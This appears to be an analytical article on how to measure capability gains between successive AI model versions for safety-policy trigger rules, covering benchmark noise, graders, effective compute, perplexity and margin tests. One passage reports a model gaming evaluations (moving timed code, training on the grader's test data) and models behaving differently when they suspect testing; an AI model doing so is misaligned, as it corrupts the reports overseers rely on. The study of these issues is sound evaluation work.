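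Messing estimated $\sigma_h$ at 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. With one harness, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 4.9 points from the second term alone, however many tasks there are. With six harnesses, that error falls to about 2.0 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which count only reruns of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16 pairs, although requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference directly.

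Successive versions from one developer probably respond to a harness more similarly than these 17 models do, so 3.5 points may be too high for them. A developer that cares only about performance in its own product, with one fixed harness, can leave out this term. The term matters for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can choose any harness.

Time limits and token budgets can produce differences as large as those between versions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% and Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard limits, a gain of about 17 points. Mythos Preview's score rose to 92.1% when Anthropic raised the time limit to four hours, about four times the original, and used corrected versions of some tasks. Comparing that score with Opus 4.6's score under the standard limits would make the gain appear to be about 27 points. The speed of the computers running the model also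 matters, because a slower service completes fewer steps before time runs out.

Testing two versions with different harnesses can even reverse their order. On a task that measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with a standard harness and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup with the standard harness. A developer that compared this result with Opus 4.6's best would conclude that the new version was worse.

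Testing both versions under identical conditions isolates the change in the model, but those conditions may not suit the new version, which might be able to use tools that did not help the old one. Testing each version in both the old set-up and the new one solves this. Comparing the versions within each set-up measures the change in the model, and comparing their best results shows how much more a determined user could do with the new version.

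The number of attempts affects a score that counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. In the Cybench results, Mythos Preview had 10 attempts per challenge and the older models had 30. Average success rates can still be compared fairly, but a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success with 10 attempts and a 96% chance with 30.

### Graders and refusals

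Anthropic revised its older Cybench scores after discovering that the grader had rejected some successful answers. Anyone comparing Mythos Preview with the previously published scores would have counted the effect of this correction as part of the difference between the models.

On two tests of reading scientific figures, Anthropic had used Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader. The grader sometimes produced badly formatted verdicts, especially after long sequences of tool use, and this lowered scores. Such errors would lower a new version's scores more if that version used tools at greater length. Anthropic switched to a newer grader and began showing it each model's written reasoning. Showing the reasoning hardly affected most scores but noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's on one of the tests. Anthropic had also added new tools, so it reran all the older models under the new conditions.

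Different grading can change a score greatly. On CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% in the public ranking by the company Artificial Analysis. Ansari and colleagues gave the model 56 of the challenges with the wording unchanged, and it scored 82.6% when they graded its answers against solutions their own experts had derived. Leaving out 14 challenges cannot explain the whole gap, because the model would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed all 14.

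Anthropic has since made its own corrected version of CritPt. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on it, while Fable 5 had scored 28.6% in the public ranking. This apparent rise of 60 points is almost useless for judging the new version, because Fable 5 scored 78.2% on the challenges that Ansari and colleagues corrected. Their question set and grader differ from Anthropic's, so even the remaining 10 points don't reliably measure improvement.

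Refusals can look like a loss of ability. Claude Fable 5's safeguards block some science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when it passed refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8, and at 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Neither figure measures Fable 5's own ability, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second marks Fable 5 wrong on questions it might have answered correctly. A developer that wants to know whether dangerous abilities have grown should compare versions without these safeguards. Anthropic notes whether each result comes from Fable 5.1 or from the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

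Evaluators also need a rule for scoring answers that are cut off. Four prompts in Messing's test of general-knowledge questions gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off at the length limit. Marking those as wrong would have raised the share of error due to prompts from under 3% to 70%.

### Training on the test and recognising it

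If both versions saw a test question in training, they may both pass it, and the question then shows no difference between them. If only the new version saw it, the result looks like a gain in ability. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to say that it had trained the model on questions from both the public training and public test sets of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. It replaced its chart of public-set scores with results on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

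Developers can estimate how much of a gain comes from memorised solutions. For three versions of SWE-bench, Anthropic used a model to judge how closely each solution copied the official one, and removed every problem on which any model's attempt looked memorised. At the detector's main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original leads ranged from 9.5 to 24.4 points, so memorisation explains little of them, provided the detector works reasonably well.

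Another method is to rewrite the questions. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test of reading charts, in its training data. It altered 100 items to change the correct answers while keeping the difficulty about the same, and Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic could not make enough comparable variants of MMMU-Pro, a test that mixes images and text, and left the score out.

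New versions may also find new ways to cheat. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, Mythos Preview moved the slow part of a program outside the section being timed. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected trials and had people check every top-scoring trial.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic noticed slightly more signs of this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.1 than in Opus 4, in scenarios with obvious clues, and warned that this could make its assessments less valid. Giving both versions the same questions does not cancel the effect if one version suspects a test more often.

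### What to hold fixed

Old scores become unreliable as prompts and graders change, so the developer needs to rerun the old version, or at least regrade its saved answers. It also has to keep that version runnable. *Benchmark Inflation* could not recreate TruthfulQA's filtered questions because the GPT-3 model used to filter them was no longer available. Anthropic struggled to reproduce Terminal-Bench results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had matched in its own tests two months earlier. Written records can also be wrong. Anthropic reported a limit of one million tokens for one Claude Opus 4.8 test, then corrected this to an unlimited budget.

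A developer comparing two versions should hold these fixed:

- the questions and the answer key, with any correction applied to both versions
- the method of choosing questions, which should not depend on the results of only one version
- the prompt, the harness and the tools, including access to the internet
- the context window, token budget, time limit and speed of the service
- the temperature, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the way the score combines them
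- the grader, its instructions and the parts of each answer that it sees
- the safeguards, and the treatment of refusals and of answers passed to another model
- the rules for unfinished answers, technical failures and cheating

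## Rules that require a new assessment after a set increase in effective compute

Even with all these conditions held fixed, a developer still has to decide how large a gain calls for a comprehensive assessment. Until early 2026 Anthropic expressed that size as a multiple of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic counted a model as "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment if at least one of these conditions held:

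- The model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, by an amount equivalent to a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of finetuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The second condition covered a broad range of improvements, including better prompts and better software for running the model as an agent. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order an assessment when neither condition held.

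Raw compute is a poor measure of progress because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute. Effective compute counts both compute and training efficiency, so doubling each raises it fourfold. Anthropic defined a $K$-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement over a pretrained model, on relevant tasks, that would result from multiplying that model's training compute by $K$. It planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science to track this during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But it called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might switch to another metric.

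### From fixed multiples to judgment

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required an evaluation at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It also required a buffer, so that a model would pass only if it seemed likely to remain safe after a further sixfold increase. Anthropic later admitted that in one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict performance that far ahead with confidence. A revision in October 2024 dropped the buffer and lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

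Other developers chose different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of finetuning progress.

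How often such a rule applies depends on the pace of development. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so that effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace the intervals would work out as follows:

| Policy | Compute interval | Months to reach it | Calendar interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 7.6 | 3 months |
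| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | 3.8 | none |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | 9.8 | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | 4x | 7.6 | 6 months |

In three of the four cases, the time limit would have triggered an evaluation before the compute multiple did. The multiple would still have helped protect against an unusually fast jump.

All three companies have since moved away from these numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 revision covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capabilities. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

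Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on fixed time intervals. The company must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, whether or not they have changed much. Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis for any "significantly more capable" release. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those it has already analysed.

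The policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic is very unlikely to mean statistical significance, since even a trivial gain can be statistically significant. Without a number, the company can consider improvements that effective compute measures badly, but outsiders have no fixed margin to check its decisions against. The old rule was only partly easier to check, because it set the multiple but not the method for estimating the increase in effective compute.

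### Reading a multiple off a scaling curve

To estimate effective compute, a developer can train baseline models with the same method and increasing amounts of compute, test them, and fit a curve of performance against compute. The developer then uses the curve to find how much compute the baseline method would need to match the new version's performance. Dividing that amount by the reference model's compute gives the multiple by which effective compute has increased.

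Over a limited range, the score on a benchmark may rise by roughly the same number of points, $b$, each time compute doubles. A gain of $D$ points is then worth $D/b$ doublings:

$$K = 2^{D/b}$$

Suppose the baseline family gains 2 points per doubling of effective compute on the 500 questions of the running example. The new version's 4-point gain then corresponds to two doublings, or the 4x increase that would have triggered Anthropic's rule. But the paired 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.5 to 7.5 points, so the change in effective compute could be between 1.2x and 13x. With the unpaired interval of −2 to 10 points, the range would be 0.5x to 32x.

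The effective-compute multiple is an exponential function of the benchmark score, so modest errors in the score become large errors in the multiple. This benchmark would give an estimate of 4x or more about 13% of the time if the true multiple were 2x, and an estimate below 4x equally often if it were 8x. Narrowing the interval around 4x to 3.0x–5.3x would take about 8,800 questions at the same flip rate.

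The slope of the curve is uncertain too. If $SE_D$ is the standard error of the gain and $SE_b$ that of the slope, and the two errors are independent, the error in the number of doublings is approximately

$$SE_{\log_2 K} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{SE_D}{b}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{D\,SE_b}{b^2}\right)^2}$$

In the running example, the slope is 2.0 points per doubling, with a standard error of 0.25. This uncertainty raises the total standard error only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.92 doublings. But asking the two versions more questions reduces only the error from the measured gain. Even if the developer knew the gain was exactly 4 points, a slope between 1.5 and 2.5 would leave the effective compute multiple between 3.0x and 6.3x.

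The curve flattens near a benchmark's ceiling, which makes the conversion almost useless. If doubling compute adds only half a point, a half-point error in the score changes the estimated compute multiple by a factor of two. The new version may also outperform every model in the baseline family, and the developer then has to extend the curve beyond its data.

Anthropic also used effective compute to set a stricter rule. If a model required security that the company did not yet have, Anthropic committed not to train models of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as at least 1x that model's effective compute. To enforce this limit, a developer has to tell whether a model still in training is just below or just above it. On the benchmark in the running example, a model at 2x would appear to be below the limit about 13% of the time.

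Combining several domains can also hide a large gain in one of them. If a new version gains 8x in coding and 1.5x in biology, the equally weighted average on a logarithmic scale is about 3.5x, which would not meet the 4x condition.

### How the baseline changes the multiple

The measured increase in effective compute can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, and that its training recipe is more than 10 times as efficient as those of leading open-weight base models. A "10x" or "50x" improvement therefore can't be interpreted unless the developer names the model used for comparison.

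The estimated efficiency gain also depends on the amount of compute at which the developer makes the comparison. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The design might improve efficiency by 1.1x in a training run of $10^{20}$ calculations and by 4x in a run of $10^{25}$. A developer that estimated the benefit from small experiments would conclude that hardly anything had changed, even though the same design would meet the 4x condition in a full-sized run without any extra compute.

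Changes in training data raise another difficulty. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using a representative recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of up to $10^{19}$ calculations, better data improved efficiency by 12.0x and better model recipes by 3.7x. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on how well they predicted a fixed text, because that depends partly on how closely a model's training data resembles the text. The benchmarks gave noisier results, so they repeated runs with different random seeds.

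### Loss as a paired measurement

Pretraining loss, which Patel and Han avoided, is much more precise when it is suitable. The developer takes a text that neither version saw in training and records the probability each version gives to each token that comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss when the logarithms are natural.

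When both versions read the same $n$ tokens, the reduction in loss is a paired difference:

$$L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(t)}{p_{\text{old}}(t)}$$

Passages that are hard for both versions largely cancel out, as difficult questions do on a benchmark. Because the comparison uses the versions' probabilities instead of written answers, it has no answer-sampling noise and no answer-key errors. The sample can also be very large. If the differences on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the tokens were independent, the standard error for a text of ten million tokens would be 0.00016.

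The differences between versions on individual tokens are not independent, since a version that has learned more about a programming language will predict thousands of tokens in the same file better. If the text consists of 10,000 files with 1,000 tokens each, and differences within a file have a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error rises sevenfold to about 0.0011, and the number of files matters more than the number of tokens.

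To turn loss into effective compute, the developer again needs a curve. In a simple model, loss falls as a power of compute, $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, which gives

$$K = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.05, a fourfold increase in effective compute would lower a loss of 0.90 to 0.84. If the standard error on that drop were 0.0011, the estimated increase would range from 3.8x to 4.2x, compared with 1.2x to 13x on the 500-question benchmark. But if $\alpha$ could be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.06, the range widens to 3.2x to 5.7x. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the curve, and running the two versions on more text would not reduce it.

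The loss of each version also has to be measured in the same unit. Developers sometimes change the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 220 tokens instead of 250, the loss per token rises by 14% even if the whole file is exactly as hard to predict as before. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for the industry

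In November 2026 OpenAI made this measure central to a safety proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal under which each company could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

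OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed held-out text from its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

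With the illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.05, a 4x increase measured by loss would have taken almost three years at the earlier rate and would take about five months at the later one. The earlier figure is hard to reconcile with how much OpenAI's models improved in those years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. That improvement came mostly from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

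Some critics questioned the measurements themselves. The same commentary relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not, the figures would understate the progress between those models, because the newer tokenizer generally produces fewer tokens. The commentary also notes that the amount of held-out text was small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the sharp bend in the curve was a measurement artefact, though it expresses doubt about his suspicion.

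The choice of code as the test text seems less serious. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open-weight models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training cutoffs. Results on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice among them had little effect on the conclusions.

People also disagree about why the loss fell so quickly in 2026. One commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research at once. The cause matters for forecasting, but a trigger rule would require a new assessment either way, because the newer models are much better at predicting text than the last ones assessed.

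On December 4 Anthropic responded with its own curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that the two companies' losses cannot be compared directly, because each measures its models on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable. These differences in measurement are an obstacle to a shared limit but not to a trigger rule, which needs only successive versions from one developer.

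Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards successful answers and actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan also warned that developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

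A limit on loss could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a concern from Anthropic's response that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models. These objections apply less to a trigger rule, which only requires testing. But a developer wanting to avoid an expensive assessment would have some of the same incentives, and could easily influence a loss figure.

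Even an accurate loss figure does not show which abilities a model has. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer can use loss to detect a large change in a model, but it needs tests of dangerous abilities to learn whether the change made the model more dangerous.

### Gains after pretraining

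oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures that Kaplan used to show what loss leaves out. The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's own index of overall ability. The last column converts the loss into effective compute relative to GPT-4o, again with the illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.05.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Multiple implied by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.0x |
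| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 1.0x |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 1.05x |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 1.9x |

The loss of o3 is almost the same as GPT-4o's, and GPT-4.5's is lower, but o3 is far more capable than either model. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, and a 4x rule based on loss would not have required a new assessment of either. Similarly, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

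Loss measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. A reasoning model's advantage comes from writing many steps of its own before it answers. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI found that this reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

Measuring effective compute by benchmark scores captures these gains, but it can give absurd multiples. Suppose the baseline family's score rises by 1 point with each doubling of pretraining compute, and reinforcement learning adds 20 points. That gain would count as 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase in effective compute. The developer would be right to order an assessment, but the millionfold figure would show little more than that the increase was well above 4x. If no amount of additional pretraining would have taught the skill, no multiple exists.

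Anthropic explained in version 2.2 that the old rule's second condition measured finetuning and similar improvements in calendar time because the company did not yet have a metric for their effect. A calendar-based condition is easy to apply, but it treats six months of little progress the same as six months of rapid progress.

Ivanov fitted a linear model to data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The fit predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved. A rule based on loss would therefore miss about 3.5 points of improvement over six months. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies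 to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity led companies to put more effort into post-training.

Loss and capability also diverged in 2026, in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, while two capability indices, ECI and METR's MCI, showed no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use more output tokens. If the divergence is real, a rule based on loss would have required too few assessments in the earlier years and might now require more than capability growth alone would justify.

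Kaplan instead proposes tracking several measures alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Testing finished models has a clear advantage for a trigger rule, because the results reflect everything the developer did after pretraining. But the developer then has to accept the larger errors of ordinary benchmarks, and should state the margin in benchmark points instead of converting it into compute.

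### Small steps and the reference model

A trigger rule can fail completely if it uses the wrong reference model. Suppose a developer releases four versions in a row, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The last column gives the gain on the benchmark in the running example, at 2 points per doubling of effective compute.

| Version | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the last fully assessed model | Total gain (points) |
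|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.2 |
| Second | 1.5x | 2.3x | 2.3 |
| Third | 1.5x | 3.4x | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 1.5x | 5.1x | 4.7 |

If the developer compared each version only with its predecessor, no comparison would reach 4x, however many versions it released. Anthropic's rule required comparing each new model with the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment, so the fourth version would have triggered a new assessment. It would then become the reference for later versions.

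The longer comparison also has more statistical power. With 500 questions and a 16% flip rate, a paired test would detect a single step of 1.2 points only about 10% of the time, but would detect the total gain of 4.7 points about 75% of the time. The 75% figure would be somewhat lower in practice, because versions separated by more training usually disagree on more questions.

Developers should make this comparison directly instead of adding up estimates from each step. If every version answers the same 500 questions once and the developer reuses those answers, the four differences add up exactly to the direct difference. But if each step uses a new set of questions, the sum of the four differences has a standard error of about 3.6 points, twice that of a direct comparison.

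A fixed multiple still allows some overshoot. A version with 3.9x the effective compute of the last one assessed would not require a new assessment, and if the next version increased effective compute by another 3.9x, the total increase since the last comprehensive assessment would be about 15x. Testing checkpoints during training would detect the increase closer to 4x. For a model just below a capability threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

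Version 3.4 uses a different reference. It requires an analysis between Risk Reports only if a newly released model is significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. In practice, this means comparing the new model with the best of them. Picking the top scorer favours lucky results, as it does with checkpoints. In the running example, answer-sampling noise gives each version's score a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the top scorer among five equally capable models would score about 1.3 points too high on average. At 2 points per doubling of effective compute, that would make a new model's multiple look smaller by a factor of about 1.6. Scoring the chosen reference model again on fresh answers would remove this bias.

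Under this wording, the reference also moves with every published analysis. If Anthropic released the four versions in the table and analysed the relevant risks of each in its system card, the fourth would trigger the requirement only if it were significantly more capable than the third, a step of only 1.5x. A series of small releases might therefore never require a separate analysis. The regular Risk Report would still have to cover the fourth version, but up to six months could pass before Anthropic published that report.

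## Showing that a new version is not notably more capable

A developer that skips a comprehensive assessment is claiming that the new version has gained little, and failing to find a significant gain does not support that claim. In the unpaired version of the running example, the 4-point gain was not significant, but the 95% interval extended to 10 points. Weak tests are more likely to produce nonsignificant results. A two-sided exact test needs at least six flips to reach significance, so it could never find a significant gain with only five questions. If a nonsignificant result were enough to skip an assessment, a developer could avoid assessments by running weak tests.

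### Testing against a margin

A non-superiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer fixes a margin $M$, the largest gain that would still count as no notable change, and starts by assuming that the true gain is at least that large. It abandons the assumption only if the results contradict it. With a measured gain $D$, the condition is

$$D + 1.645 \times SE < M$$

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. If the true gain is $M$ or more, this bound falls below $M$ at most 5% of the time.

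Suppose the margin is 5 points and the new version scores 1 point higher. The upper bound is about 4.0 points with the paired standard error of 1.8, so the version passes, but about 6.1 points with the unpaired standard error of 3.1, so it does not pass. Both calculations use the same answers, so a developer that ignores the pairing would order an assessment it didn't need.

Whether a gain is significant and whether it is below the margin are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible:

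| Measured gain (points) | Standard error | Upper bound | Significant gain? | Below the 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.1 | No | Not shown |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1.8 | 7.0 | Yes | Not shown |

A 3-point gain with a small standard error is real but too small to matter under this margin. The 4-point gain in the running example is also real, but it could exceed the margin.

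The number of questions needed depends on how far the true gain $\delta$ lies below the margin. For an 80% chance of passing,

$$N = \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\,F}{(M-\delta)^2}$$

At a flip rate of 16%, a new version that is as capable as the old one needs about 400 questions to pass with a 5-point margin. A version that has truly gained 1 point needs about 620, and one that has gained 3 points needs about 2,500, even though both gains are within the margin.

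If no answers flip, the standard error is zero and the developer needs an exact upper bound instead, which is the gain $g$ that solves $(1-g)^n = 0.05$ for a test of $n$ questions. For 35 questions, the bound is 8 points. If no answers flip, a test needs at least 59 questions to rule out a 5-point gain.

Equivalence testing adds a limit on losses, so the gain must lie between $-M$ and $+M$. The paired example also passes this test, because its bounds are −2.0 and 4.0. A trigger rule needs only the upper limit, but a large unexplained loss still deserves investigation, because refusals or a faulty harness may be hiding the new version's ability.

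The developer has to choose the margin, because the statistics cannot determine it. One reasonable basis is how far the old version was below the level of capability that would cause concern. A margin of 5 points is safe if the old version was 20 points below that level, but if it was only 3 points below, the new version could reach the level and still be within the margin. The developer also has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could always choose one that the new version meets.

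### Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4

In August 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 was not notably more capable than Claude Opus 4, and published scores for both versions. It ran only automated tests, with no human trials or expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour), and gave low priority to tests that had become too easy.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Change |
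|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, challenges solved | 16 of 35 | 18 of 35 | Better |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset, average solved | 16.6 of 42 | 18.4 of 42 | Better |
| Creative biology | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | Better |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 0.68 | 0.69 | Better |
| SeqQA (biological sequences) | 0.69 | 0.71 | Better |
| Cloning Scenarios | 0.55 | 0.56 | Better |
| FigQA (scientific figures) | 0.48 | 0.46 | Worse |
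| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Better |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Worse |
| Kernel optimisation, best speed-up | 72.65x | 58.47x | Worse |
| Time-series forecasting, lowest error | 6.15 | 6.541 | Worse |
| Text-based reinforcement learning, best score | 0.625 | 0.425 | Worse |
| Language-model training, average best speed-up | 2.993x | 2.837x | Worse |
| Four-legged robot control, top score | 1.25 | 1.183 | Worse |
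| Novel compiler, basic tests passed | 64.44% | 74.4% | Better |
| Novel compiler, advanced tests passed | 9.44% | 6.81% | Worse |

Eight scores improved and eight got worse, which is what two equally able versions would produce on average. But six of the seven AI research scores at the bottom of the table got worse, while seven of the other nine scores improved. Four of the six declines are in scores that record only the best result, which can depend on one lucky run.

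Anthropic concluded that the new version showed no significant differences on the tests meant to rule out the next level of dangerous capability, and described the lower scores as within expected fluctuations. Both claims are plausible, but neither establishes how large a gain the tests could have missed.

On Cybench the net gain was two challenges, or 5.7 points. Anthropic did not publish how many challenges changed between solved and unsolved, so the error can be calculated only by assuming a pattern of gains and losses. Even in the most favourable case, where the new version solved two extra challenges and lost none, the exact upper bound on the true gain is about 17 points, or almost six of the 35 challenges. With five gains and three losses, the upper bound is 19 points by the usual formula and 25 by the unpaired calculation. The test therefore cannot exclude a true gain several challenges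 larger than the two observed.

The SWE-bench result is similar. With one attempt at each of the 42 problems, Wang's rule of thumb for paired variance would give a standard error of about 3.2 problems and an upper bound on the gain of about 7 problems. The scores are averages over several attempts, so the true standard error is smaller. If averaging halved it, the upper bound would still be 4.4 problems, or more than 10 percentage points. For creative biology, the observed gain is 0.01, but the unpaired upper bound is 0.12 if the published ranges are 95% margins and 0.22 if they are standard errors.

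Publishing the gains and losses on each test would let outsiders calculate the paired error. Publishing success rates per attempt would help even more on Cybench, where Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. If the chance of success on a challenge rose from 5% to 50% per attempt in a new version, the chance of counting it as solved would rise only from 79% to almost 100%, so the published score could stay the same.

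These weaknesses don't show that Anthropic applied its rule wrongly. The rule depended on effective compute and elapsed development time, not on a margin for any of these tests, and the two releases were only about three months apart. But Anthropic didn't estimate the increase in effective compute, and the increase can't be estimated from the scores alone. The SWE-bench subset's actual slope is unknown, but if it gained 2 points per doubling of effective compute, like the benchmark in the running example, the observed 4.3-point gain would correspond to slightly more than a fourfold increase.

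The addendum has stronger evidence about how capable the new version is than about how much it improved. Its average speed-up on language-model training was 2.8x, below the threshold of 4x, and its best score on text-based reinforcement learning was 0.425, below the threshold of 0.9. A model can improve noticeably and still be far enough below a threshold not to be dangerous in that respect.

### Extending an old finding to the new version

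Anthropic did not commission new tests of Opus 4.1 from its government partners before release. It considered their findings about Opus 4 still relevant. A paired comparison can quantify this kind of reasoning if the developer knows how results on a cheap automated test relate to results on an expensive one.

Suppose experts have measured the old version's result $U_{\text{old}}$ in a costly trial, and each point gained on the automated test is worth $k$ points in that trial. Then

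$$U_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{old}} + kD$$

$$SE_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{SE_U^2 + k^2\,SE_D^2}$$

The errors add in this way if the trial and the automated test are independent and $k$ is known. Suppose the old version scored 40 in the trial, with a standard error of 4, and a score of 55 would cause concern. With a paired gain of 1 point, a standard error of 1.8 and a $k$ of 1, the new version's estimated score is 41, with a standard error of 4.4. The upper bound is about 48, so the developer can extend the trial's finding to the new version. Using the unpaired error would raise the bound only to about 49, because most of the uncertainty comes from the original trial, and better automated testing cannot reduce that part.

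The finding also becomes weaker with each new version. If each one gains another point and the developer compares it only with its predecessor, on fresh questions, the errors accumulate along with the gains. The upper bound is about 54 after five versions and about 56 after six, which is past the level of concern. Comparing the sixth version directly with the one in the trial would give a bound of about 53 if the paired error stayed at 1.8.

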